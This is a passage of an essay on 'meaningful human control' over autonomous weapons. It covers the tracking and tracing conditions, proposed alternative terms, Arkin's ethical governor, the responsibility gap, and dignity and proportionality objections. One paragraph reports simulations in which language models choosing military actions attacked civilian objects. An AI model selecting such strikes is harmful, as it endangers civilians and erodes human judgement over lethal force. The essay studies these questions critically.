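They use John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of *guidance control* (1998), which has two conditions. One is that the process behind a decision (the "mechanism") must be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and act on them, across a broad enough range of situations. A man with severe agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go outside, such as someone in the street needing his help, and still be unable to act on it.

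The other condition is that the mechanism must be the agent's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly blame or praise her for them, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashing undermines this ownership, but tossing a coin doesn't, so someone who knowingly settles an important matter that way can't use the toss as an excuse.

Responsiveness to reasons is a capacity, and a person can have it without using it. A thief who would have stopped for a good enough reason is responsible for the theft, even though he ignored the reasons he had.

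### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its sensors, its screens and its crew as parts of one decision-making mechanism, and adapt both conditions to it.

Under the *tracking condition*, the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software separate the person from the explosion. Its behaviour has to change when the relevant facts or the people's reasons change.

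The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A belief tracks the truth only if you would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Suppose you leave the room when Federer is about to win a Wimbledon final and come back to see him win. While you were away, rain stopped the match and the broadcaster switched to last year's final, which he also won. Later he wins the real match. Your belief that he is champion was justified and turned out to be true, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

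For a weapon, the test might concern children at the target. The system would have to detect whether any were present and change its behaviour as the relevant people's moral reasons require.

A good record is not enough to show that a weapon is under meaningful human control, because the weapon may be relying on the wrong features to identify targets. In one well-known experiment, a program distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, since most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Such a program can be right every time until it is given a photograph of a husky in snow. A munition that recognised enemy tanks by the background would have the same fault.

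The *tracing condition* concerns people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both of these requirements:

- she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it
- she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her morally because of those effects and her role.

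The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know exactly where a weapon fails, but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overrate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Everyone means well, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that this leaves a responsibility gap.

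The phrase "in a position to understand" is unclear. It would include a commander who skipped her training, since she could have understood the weapon. That is fair for assigning blame, but a weapon could then meet the condition while nobody actually understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to do more than find someone to blame. They want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and this requires actual understanding.

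They present both conditions as necessary for control, but they do not think control makes a weapon good. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants, she understands it, and she is clearly guilty, so on their account it is under meaningful human control.

### Approving without control, and control without approving

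Suppose the target-recommending software marks a house as a weapons store. The operator sees a map, a score of 0.87 and a button, and has twenty seconds to decide. A family moved into the house that morning, but the software's data don't show this, and the operator has no picture of the house. The system fails the tracking condition because the software would recommend the strike, and the operator would approve it, whether or not the family was there.

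It may also fail tracing, because nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility for what it does. The engineers know that the scores are unreliable for houses with many visitors, but they assume that operators check. The operator accepts responsibility for her approvals, but she thinks that 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance of being right.

Small Wars Journal suggests some simpler tests for software like this: whether the operator can explain why the software recommended the target, whether she realistically has time for a legal assessment, and whether a human makes the final decision. This operator would pass only the last test. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* proposes rules that would prevent such a system from being the primary basis for a decision to kill.

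The army could give the operator a live picture of the house, the evidence behind the score, a second source to check, more time, training on known failures and the authority to refuse. The system could then meet both conditions, although its level on Sharkey's scale would not change, because the software would still propose one target and a person would still approve it.

The warship's gun is nearly the opposite case. The crew's reasons include protecting the ship and sparing airliners and friendly aircraft, while the gun responds only to things like speed and heading. On the open sea, far from any air route, this may be enough, because almost anything that approaches with a missile's speed and heading is a missile. When a friendly aircraft is due, the crew switch off automatic mode. The gun, the crew and the choice of where to use it can together track the relevant reasons. If the captain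 understands the gun's limits and knows that she will answer for what it hits, the tracing condition is also met, even though nobody approves each shot.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about self-driving cars. If a car handles cyclists badly, a city can keep it under control by giving it a separate lane.

One could object that the gun resembles the program that looked for snow, since speed and heading are only signs that something is a missile. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship might trigger the gun. Whether the gun passes the test depends on how many unusual situations the test includes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold. A sensible threshold would cover the situations in which a crew might foreseeably leave the gun on, so whether the gun passes would again depend on where the ship is.

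Other writers disagree about how close to the attack a person has to be. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro thinks that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks that NATO's planning procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that procedures alone will give commanders the understanding they need. A general would have to know, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the law where it is used, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could hack it.

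*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) gives a stricter definition, under which humans alone make moral decisions. A torpedo can meet this definition because people make the moral decision before launch and the torpedo only carries it out. But the definition also excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences a moral decision. Taken literally, that would rule out the recommending software, however careful its operator was, because recommendations are meant to influence decisions.

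### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human moral reasons but does not specify whose. These could be the operator's, the designers' or the legislators'. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should follow.

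Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons on a "proximity scale" (described in Veluwenkamp 2022). When a car steers right, the reason closest to that action may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway. More distant reasons include her plan to get home and her wish to be rested for work. With a munition, the operator's intention to hit a truck would be close, the battalion's plan to hold a bridge further, and the government's reasons for fighting further still.

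The scale helps engineers see how reasons are related, but it does not settle conflicts between them. Suppose an operator orders a strike on a truck, and headquarters has programmed the munition never to strike within 200 metres of a hospital. If the munition aborts, it follows headquarters' reasons over the operator's, which usually seems right. But if the truck is about to fire a rocket at the hospital, aborting defeats the rule's purpose. The munition would have to respond to the reason behind the rule, which a fixed distance cannot capture.

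Veluwenkamp raises a different problem, which is that "reason" can mean two things. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain and a desire to stay dry. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who brings an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but may have no normative one.

The difference between motivating and normative reasons is more serious in war. A commander may want to destroy a building because she believes it is a barracks, when it is a school. A munition that tracked her motivating reasons would attack, while one that tracked normative reasons would not. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must refer to normative reasons. In the theories behind that condition, a manipulated person can act on her own beliefs and desires and still lack control, because she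 fails to respond to the good reasons against what she is doing.

This seems to conflict with the case of the unlawful commander. She has no good reason for her attack, so if control requires tracking normative reasons, her weapon might not be under control even when it carries out her crime perfectly. That would be an odd conclusion, since she is clearly guilty.

The example of the thief suggests a solution. The commander could recognise the reasons against the attack, and the weapon would have obeyed if she had called it off. So the commander and the weapon together could have responded to good reasons, even though she chose not to. On this reading, the weapon has to follow the person, and the person has to be capable of following good reasons. A commander who attacked a school by honest mistake could then still have had meaningful control, as long as she could have found out what the building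 was. Many people would accept that, since people in control of what they are doing still make mistakes.

Veluwenkamp also argues that the account conflicts with some moral theories. On many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, reasons are the same for everyone. If a strike would kill ten patients, everyone has a reason against it. A weapon that responded to this fact would be tracking everyone's reasons, so tracking could not show that the commander, rather than a stranger, was in control. This is a problem if tracking is supposed to help identify who is responsible. A defender could reply that the tracing condition is meant to identify that person.

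### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, takes tracking to mean that a system identifies the relevant reasons, weighs them and acts on the result. He points out that the weighing may not favour a single action, even when the list of reasons is complete and accurate.

Suppose a commander can delay an enemy column by bombing either a bridge or a depot. Bombing the bridge would delay it by one day and probably kill two civilians, while bombing the depot would delay it by three days and probably kill five. She may reasonably think neither option is better, but this need not mean they are exactly equal. If they were, an extra hour of delay from bombing the bridge would make the bridge the better choice. Most people, however, would still be unsure.

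Software that shows only one recommendation has to pick one even when two targets, such as a bridge and a depot, are equally defensible. It might pick the bridge because an engineer once chose a number for how many hours of delay are worth one death. The operator sees only "bridge" on her screen, so she doesn't learn that choosing the depot would have been just as defensible.

Kozlovski thinks cases like this cause trouble for both conditions. Part of the trouble for tracing is that responsibility can mean several things, including being open to blame and being able to explain a decision. In the example, the operator could explain why bombing the bridge was acceptable, but not why the army bombed it instead of the depot.

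This is a good reason to change the software, but it does not seem to refute the tracking condition. The condition could require only that a system never recommend an option when another is clearly better. When several options remain, the system could show them all and let a person choose. The reasons would still not determine the choice, but a person would at least have made it knowingly.

### Measuring control

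The conditions can be met to different degrees, even though they are called "necessary". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "sufficient" responsiveness, and allow the required amount to vary with the setting. Article 36 likewise says that its elements add up to an extent of control, which people then have to judge sufficient or not. In *Meaningful human control* (2023), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose properties that developers can act on.

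Testers could measure some of this. They might give the recommending software 200 pairs of cases that differ only in whether children are at the target. Suppose the software withdraws its recommendation in 160 of the 200 cases with children, or 80 per cent. If operators with a live picture and five minutes to decide reject half of the remaining 40 recommendations, the software and operators together respond correctly in 180 cases, or 90 per cent. With twenty seconds and no picture, the operators might reject none, and the combined rate would stay at 80 per cent. The testers could also prepare pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as snow. If the recommendation changes in 30 of 200 such pairs, it depends partly on something that should not affect it.

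Tests like these measure only responses to reasons that someone thought to include. An officer is valuable for noticing things the test designers didn't anticipate, such as a farmer towing a wrecked tank to a scrapyard.

Tracing is harder to score, and an average would be misleading. Suppose the programmers score 95 out of 100 for understanding a weapon and 10 for accepting responsibility, while the commanders score 30 and 100. The averages are 62.5 for understanding and 55 for responsibility, which might look tolerable even though no one scores well on both.

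### Whether the phrase is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". The group Article 36 replied that critics of the word "meaningful" miss the point, because replacing it with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. The group had always offered the phrase to start a discussion about which elements of control are necessary.

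The word "meaningful" is vague, as are some legal terms, such as "reasonable care". Courts have given that phrase content by deciding many cases, but there are few cases about autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of the requirement have not settled its content. Diplomats have meanwhile tried other wording, such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

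Scott Robbins thinks the whole phrase "meaningful human control" is unclear, not just the word "meaningful." According to CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary from the University of Bonn, he asks which humans the phrase refers to, whether the control or the things under control must be meaningful, and what a person is controlling, which might be the training data, the inputs or the outputs. Two officials could both promise meaningful human control over the recommending software, one meaning that engineers chose its training data and the other that an operator checks every target.

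Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, considers what human control is for. People expect it to ensure safety, dignity and responsibility, which can require different things. In one example Davidovic discusses, an algorithm misidentifies a man carrying a carpet as a combatant. If the purpose is safety, a person should check the algorithm's identification only if checking prevents more mistakes than it causes. If the purpose is dignity, perhaps a person should decide even when the algorithm is more accurate. If it is responsibility, someone has to know enough to be fairly held responsible for the decision.

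People who demand control have different purposes. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do, so a safer weapon would not satisfy them. Davidovic's question seems the best one to ask first, because it shifts the dispute from the phrase to people's aims. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, adds that policymakers need a taxonomy of the ways people can exert control.

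In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof proposes starting with how armed forces choose and attack targets in practice. In a planned air strike, analysts, lawyers and commanders may settle on the target long before the pilot takes off, so someone who looks only at the pilot will see little control. But when control is spread among many people, each may assume somebody else has checked. Article 36's demand for a judgement at the tactical level guards against this, but it requires one person to judge things that a whole staff would normally assess.

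### Proposed replacements

Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes replacing "meaningful" control with "mindful" control. Holland Michel considers "meaningful" both vague and passive, since an army can install an off switch and appoint a responsible officer without anyone paying attention. Under mindful control, the user is present, conscious and undistracted. The user also practises *metacognition*, or awareness of one's own thinking, so she notices when she is too tired, stressed or biased to make a good decision. The weapon's screen can help, for instance by requiring her to check another source for civilians before she can approve an attack.

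Attention to the operator's state of mind is useful, and the earlier lists largely leave it out. But "mindful" may not be more precise than "meaningful". A calm and attentive operator who sees only a score of 0.87 is still not in control, although a mindful one might notice this and refuse to proceed. Holland Michel also writes that "it is impossible to rush a mindful act". If so, a crew with seconds to stop a missile could be mindful when they switched the gun on, but hardly about each shot.

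Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the term, and suggests mindfulness as a yardstick for investigators as well. The old phrase still has defenders, such as DiNapoli (2026), who argues in *The End of the Loop* for meaningful human control of AI by the US Department of Defense. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes another term, and would have people give their authorisation beforehand through "advance control directives".

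According to Holland Michel, Toby Drinkall would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human deliberation", so that decisions to use force always require human reasoning. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the erosion of such deliberation among the risks of AI systems that propose plans to commanders. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly warns that judgement may become a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

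Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose the military actions. All three models attacked civilian objects, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since replaced them, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But they do show that if operators approve whatever a model suggests, an army could change how many civilian targets it attacks just by changing its software supplier.

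Under all these proposals, the person in the light-bulb room would lack meaningful control. For an operator of the recommending software, each proposal would add a requirement that the others do not clearly include.

| Proposal | What it would add for the operator |
|---|---|
| Article 36 | Make a fresh judgement for each attack, without relying on approval of a wider operation |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Know enough to judge whether the strike is lawful, and train on the system |
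| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Check beforehand that the system will let her act on the relevant moral reasons, and accept that she will answer for it |
| Robbins | Know exactly what she controls, such as the search area or the final list |
| Davidovic | Fit her role to its purpose, and leave a task to the machine if safety is the only aim and her checks make things worse |
| Ekelhof | Know which decisions others made earlier in the planning, and which are left to her |
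| Holland Michel | Monitor her own state of mind, and stop if she is too tired or distracted |
| Drinkall | Reason through the case for and against the strike instead of only checking the recommendation |

An operator could meet most of these demands at once, but some can conflict. Suppose trials of a missile-defence system showed that even alert operators stopped more correct shots than mistaken ones. If safety were the only purpose of control, the operators should intervene less. But Holland Michel would want them to stay mentally engaged, and Drinkall would want them to have time to reason, which they would not have with a missile incoming.

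## Whether judgement built in at the design stage counts as control

A crew with seconds to stop a missile has no time to reason about the shot, so most of the thinking has to happen earlier. The people who design, test and launch an autonomous weapon make many decisions before it attacks anything. If those decisions count as control, a weapon could be under human control even while it finds and attacks targets with nobody watching.

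### The case for embedded judgement

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that control is spread over a weapon's life rather than exercised in a single act like pulling a trigger. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator's screen will show. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set the area, duration and kinds of target. Operators adjust the weapon, watch it and stop it if something goes wrong. The paper argues that operators in some ways have the least control, because they get tired or cannot keep up with the machine, although public debate treats them as the main safeguard. A commander who confines a munition to a patch of desert for ten minutes may prevent more mistakes than an operator who tries to intervene at the last moment.

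In the strongest version of the case for counting design-stage judgement as control, people choose what a loitering munition may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints. They test it until they know how it behaves within those limits. A commander who knows the test results and the area then decides to launch it. After that, the munition only carries out their choices, so its attacks are under human control.

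We accept this reasoning elsewhere. An investor can instruct her broker's computer to sell her shares if the price falls below ten pounds. The sale is still her decision even if it happens while she is asleep.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends the claim that the munition only carries out human choices, even though it picks one tank and passes over another. The law defines attacks as "acts of violence", and Wood argues that only agents can act and that weapons are not agents. Weapons "execute processes", as a guided missile does when it follows its programming, so the attack is an act of the people who launched the weapon. Wood says people are also the only ones who act when a weapon learns or behaves partly at random, though commanders may use such weapons on fewer missions because they are harder to predict.

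This seems right about who acts, but it doesn't show how much control that person has. Suppose a fault at the stock exchange makes the share price drop to nine pounds for one second. The computer sells, and the investor is still the only agent, but she has lost her shares in a situation she had not anticipated. The case for embedded judgement therefore depends mostly on how well people can anticipate what the weapon will encounter.

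### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has tried to put much more judgement into the machine. His *ethical governor* is software that blocks attacks that would break encoded rules. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

In a chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, and it feels no fear or anger. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which Arkin mentions as a possible factor in the American cruiser *Vincennes*' shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

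Suppose a drone's control software has found an enemy convoy and proposes to bomb it. The governor is meant to work as follows:

1. Before the mission, people must have authorised lethal force, and somebody must have accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor intercepts the proposed attack before the command reaches the weapons.
3. It turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". If it is not certain enough that the target is an enemy, it blocks the attack.
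4. It compares the statements with a stored list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and others from the rules of engagement, the orders that say when force is allowed on this mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
6. It estimates the damage from each available weapon and release point, and searches for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians. A table states how much harm is acceptable for a target of a given importance. If every option exceeds that amount, it blocks the attack.
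7. It either lets the attack go ahead or reports which rule stopped it.

This is more ambitious than the "minimally-just" AI that Galliott and Scholz proposed, which only looks for things the weapon must not hit. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises people about their responsibility before a mission.

Arkin's group tried the governor in simulations. In one, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural site. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it let the drone drop the bomb. In the hypothetical figures used, the convoy had an importance of 2 out of 5, and the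 table allowed a low level of civilian harm for such targets.

Whoever filled in that table made the moral judgement that a minor convoy can be worth a few civilian lives. That judgement is at least written down where other people can criticise it, but it is about a category, and nobody considered this particular taxi. An officer might have waited two minutes to see if the taxi drove away. The software searched only through weapons and release points, so waiting was not one of its options.

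The governor also depends on the drone's sensors. If they identify a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, and nothing else nearby triggers a prohibition, the governor will approve the attack. Arkin assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately enough. In 2017 he thought such software was probably a decade or two from use in battle. He told Hyman, a technology writer, that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design.

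In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark objects to the comparison with soldiers. If machines only have to beat the human record, armies could accept worse machines whenever soldiers behaved worse. This is a fair warning about how to set a standard, but a civilian in the search area would presumably still prefer the machine if it were less likely than a soldier to kill her.

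### Twenty minutes after launch

Suppose a commander launches the loitering munition against armoured vehicles in a valley. It has no radio link and no governor. Twenty minutes later, it comes within reach of two vehicles. On one, the crew have turned the gun to the rear, opened the hatches and climbed on top. Sparrow (2015) describes this in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* as the usual way for tank crews to surrender. The other vehicle has stopped beside a bus full of civilians. Both match the stored profile, so the munition may dive on either.

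| Question | Who decided it | When |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an armoured vehicle? | The engineers | Perhaps years before |
| Should the munition be able to detect surrender, or buses? | The engineers and the ministry that ordered it | Perhaps years before |
| Where should it search, and for how long? | The commander | Before launch |
| Is the likely harm to civilians in the valley acceptable? | The commander | Before launch |
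| Should these soldiers die after surrendering? | Nobody | |
| Is this vehicle worth the lives of the people on this bus? | Nobody | |

Accepting a small risk of something is different from choosing it when it happens, so the commander did not decide the last two questions just by launching the munition knowing that such things might happen. If she had seen the vehicles, she would presumably have called off both attacks. The munition would dive whether or not the crew had surrendered, so in these cases it fails the tracking condition.

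Sparrow compares the case with that of a torpedo, which can run for as long as forty minutes before it hits a ship. If the ship surrenders in that time and is sunk anyway, he calls it a tragedy but not a war crime. The munition's flight is shorter, so the twenty minutes alone cannot explain why its attack seems worse. A better explanation is that nobody ever looked at the tank crew, whereas the officer who fired the torpedo had looked at the ship and seen no sign of surrender.

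Sparrow describes the torpedo as on a "tight leash" and a weapon that roams for a long time or chooses among many unseen targets as on a "long leash". He gives two reasons to worry about long leashes. The duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person in danger, in which case a low average risk does not fulfil it. Using such a weapon may also come close to denying quarter, which means fighting without giving enemies a chance to surrender. But the risk of hitting someone who has surrendered might be very low, and Sparrow says he remains conflicted.

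Wood is much less worried. The law protects soldiers who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and it judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. A soldier clearing a trench can see who is wounded, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the law expects less of the pilot. By the same reasoning, a commander who could not have known that the crew would surrender has not broken the rule.

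The commander could not know who was out of the fight partly because she chose a weapon that sent her no information. If ignorance were always an excuse, armies would have a reason to buy weapons without cameras or radio links. Wood limits the excuse by insisting that attackers find out, as far as they can, who is out of the fight. So if the commander had an equally effective munition with a camera and a link, being unable to see through the cheaper one would be a poor defence.

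### Who answers for the deaths

The best-known objection to autonomous weapons is that they create a responsibility gap. Sparrow made the argument in a 2007 article. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death.
2. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, the candidates are the programmers, the commander and the machine.
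3. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limitations, and they are not the authors of what an autonomous machine does.
4. The commander is not responsible, because she did not control what the machine chose.
5. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's dilemma is that an army can keep either a weapon's autonomy or human responsibility for what the weapon does. The army could keep a person responsible by having someone oversee every decision, but it would lose the speed that made the weapon attractive, and enemies would attack the communication link.

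Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not fully control, but he is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow thinks a machine could be in the same position, independent enough that it would be unfair to blame the commander, but not independent enough for anyone to blame the machine.

The comparison with child soldiers may support the other side. We blame commanders severely for sending children into battle, partly because they are arming people who cannot be responsible for how they use their weapons. Sparrow could reply that we blame commanders for using children, not for any particular death. But if a child shoots a prisoner, most of us would probably hold the commander responsible for the shooting too, as we hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash he did not choose.

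Galliott likewise holds designers responsible when their weapons malfunction. In Galliott and Forge, he adds that autonomous systems can carry out "value-laden decisions embedded in their design", and that digital records could make it easier to trace those decisions to the people who made them. He wants governments to share responsibility with manufacturers, in case manufacturers put profit first.

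Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes the same point about commanders. A commander may not know that the weapon will attack a particular bus, but she does know that it may do something unforeseen. Launching it can therefore be reckless, because she imposes that risk on everyone in the area. Leveringhaus also questions whether killing is permissible only if someone can answer for it. On one common view, it depends on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. States can also compensate victims for harm that nobody ordered, as the United States did for Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and murdered civilians.

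These replies work well when somebody was careless. Suppose the engineers tested the munition thoroughly, the commander had good evidence that the valley was empty, and the munition still destroyed a bus. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. But a careful artillery crew can also fire a shell just before a bus comes round the corner, and most people would call that an accident. A responsibility gap exists only when nobody can answer for a *wrongful* harm, and it is not clear that such accidents are wrongful.

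Cases in which many people were each slightly careless are more troubling. The tracing condition is one response. Patrick Taylor Smith, writing in Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, would instead hold people collectively responsible.

Holding the commander responsible creates a problem for those who defend these weapons. Sparrow points out that if launching the munition is the attack, it seems to be an attack on everything the munition might hit. The commander has therefore attacked a crew that had surrendered. She may have an excuse, since she did not know about the surrender. But defenders of the weapons cannot hold her responsible for everything the munition does and also say that the machine killed the surrendered crew by itself.

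### Dying without anyone having considered it

A different objection would apply even if the commander accepted full responsibility. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill requires human deliberation about the case. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a similar concern in a report to the Human Rights Council. Put simply, the argument is:

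1. Killing a person respects their dignity only if some human being considers whether that person should die.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a person as its target, no human being considers this.
3. So the killing violates the person's dignity, even if it is lawful and the weapon is accurate.

The usual reply is that artillery and mines also kill people without anyone considering them individually. Leveringhaus separates the "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants, which a person makes, from the "micro-choice" of one combatant over another, which happens in the machine. He doubts that the micro-choice matters, because a mortar crew does not choose among the soldiers it kills.

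A critic might answer that the mortar crew at least understand what it is to die. Leveringhaus replies that this sets a high standard for modern war. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed assigned coordinates from 15,000 feet, and he doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. In his view, either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none do.

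The claim that autonomous weapons are no worse than mines is a weak defence of them, because most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

Artillery is the better comparison, but it leaves out a difference that Leveringhaus himself emphasises. Soldiers can refuse an order to kill, and historically they have often held their fire. A gunner who sees a white flag through binoculars can stop before the next shell, but nobody can call off the munition once it has been launched without a radio link. Enemark likewise counts it as a moral loss when people can no longer show mercy to an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill.

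The loss of the chance to show mercy is probably the most persuasive part of the dignity objection, but it does not justify an absolute ban. Soldiers have no right to mercy from their enemies, and Leveringhaus accepts that the loss could be worthwhile if autonomous weapons saved enough lives. He thinks it raises the standard that defenders of these weapons have to meet.

In the collection by Lucas and colleagues, Leonard Kahn suggests that using an autonomous weapon in a just war meets a basic standard of respect for dignity if the weapon does what a responsible soldier would do. The attack must be militarily necessary, and the weapon must distinguish combatants from civilians, refrain from targeting civilians, and minimise harm to them. Kahn leaves open whether machines can do this. Engineers could work towards this standard of dignity, although Asaro could object that it leaves out the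 human consideration he asked for.

### Acting for the right reasons

Madock summarises two more arguments that Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made in 2015. One is that machines can only follow rules, and no list of rules can capture moral judgement. If so, the ethical governor would remain incomplete however many prohibitions its programmers added.

Machine learning weakens this argument. A program can learn to recognise faces even though nobody can write down rules for doing so, and perhaps one could learn some moral judgement the same way. But this would not help the case for embedded judgement much. The programmers of the governor can point to the rule that protects cemeteries and say why they included it. A machine that learned its judgement from a million examples might do better in cases nobody foresaw, but it would be harder to say that it was carrying out a judgement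 its designers had made.

They also argue that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They imagine a racist soldier in a just war who obeys every rule but kills because he hates the enemy, and it seems wrong to send him. They then imagine a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by killing. If it is wrong to send him too, they argue, it is wrong to send a machine, which has no moral reasons at all.

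Wood's account of agency suggests a reply. If the munition does not act, it does not need reasons of its own, any more than a bullet does. The commander has a good reason to launch it, which is to stop the armoured column. This reply works for an ordinary strike on a tank in that column but not for a strike on the crew that surrendered, because stopping the column is no reason to kill people who have already given up.

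The example of the sociopath is also less clear than it looks. If he reliably killed fewer civilians than his comrades did, the people in the next village might well want the army to send him. His motives would still be a defect, but avoiding that defect might not justify more civilian deaths.

#### An ideal war

Madock tries to refute objections of this kind all at once. He imagines that states agree to settle wars by sending only autonomous weapons into a zone without people, and to accept the result as they would that of a duel. No one is hurt, and he stipulates that the outcome brings no tyranny or other injustice. Such a war seems permissible. But if it is always wrong to deploy weapons that cannot respect people or act for the right reasons, this war would be wrong too. Madock concludes that we should reject theories that imply this. He says the responsibility gap might remain, but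 would be a minor drawback compared with saving so many lives.

The thought experiment refutes the view that autonomous weapons are wrong whatever they are used for. It does not seem to refute the theories he discusses, because they are most plausible as claims about killing people. In the ideal war, there is nobody to disrespect or to kill for bad reasons or no reason. A ship's gun that shoots down unmanned missiles is a real example that shows much the same thing. We cannot decide from either case whether to launch the munition over a valley with a bus in it.

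Madock says he is not arguing for armies to use autonomous weapons, and that one could also read his argument as supporting a human decision behind every lethal use.

### Whether an earlier judgement stays valid

The remaining objection is about law. Applied to the munition, it goes like this:

1. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the civilian harm and the military advantage to be expected at the time.
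2. Both can change after the launch.
3. The munition cannot weigh them, and nobody else does so after the launch.
4. So nobody can make sure that each of its attacks is proportionate.

Enemark argues that no machine could weigh a military objective against human lives. He thinks the trade-off cannot be calculated because the two have no common measure. A machine may detect something shaped like a rifle, but a person has to judge who is carrying it and why.

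The natural reply is that the commander can do the weighing beforehand if she limits the area and duration of the search enough that nothing important is likely to change. Suppose a civilian vehicle comes close to an enemy tank about once every two hours, at random times. The chance of this happening is about 15 per cent during a twenty-minute search and less than 1 per cent during a one-minute search.

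Limits of this kind do not always work. Enemark gives the example of the Harpy, which cannot exceed a set time or leave a set area, and attacks only radars. It can still kill people who unexpectedly come near the radar, because it apparently cannot detect them and abort. The same limits would be safer around a radar on a remote island than around one at an airport.

Judging many possible strikes together can also lead the commander to approve a strike she would reject on its own. Suppose she sends 20 munitions after 20 tanks and expects one of the tanks to be beside a bus with 30 civilians in it. That is an average of 1.5 civilian deaths per tank. If she believes that destroying a tank can justify up to two civilian deaths, she will judge the operation acceptable, even though one strike will kill 30 people. If she could check each target first, she could cancel that strike, save 30 lives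 and still destroy 19 tanks.

Under the ICRC's reading of the law, she could not rely on the average, because *every* possible strike has to be lawful. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. With a munition that reports nothing, this may never become apparent to anyone. The rule then does not protect the people on the bus, even though nobody has openly broken it.

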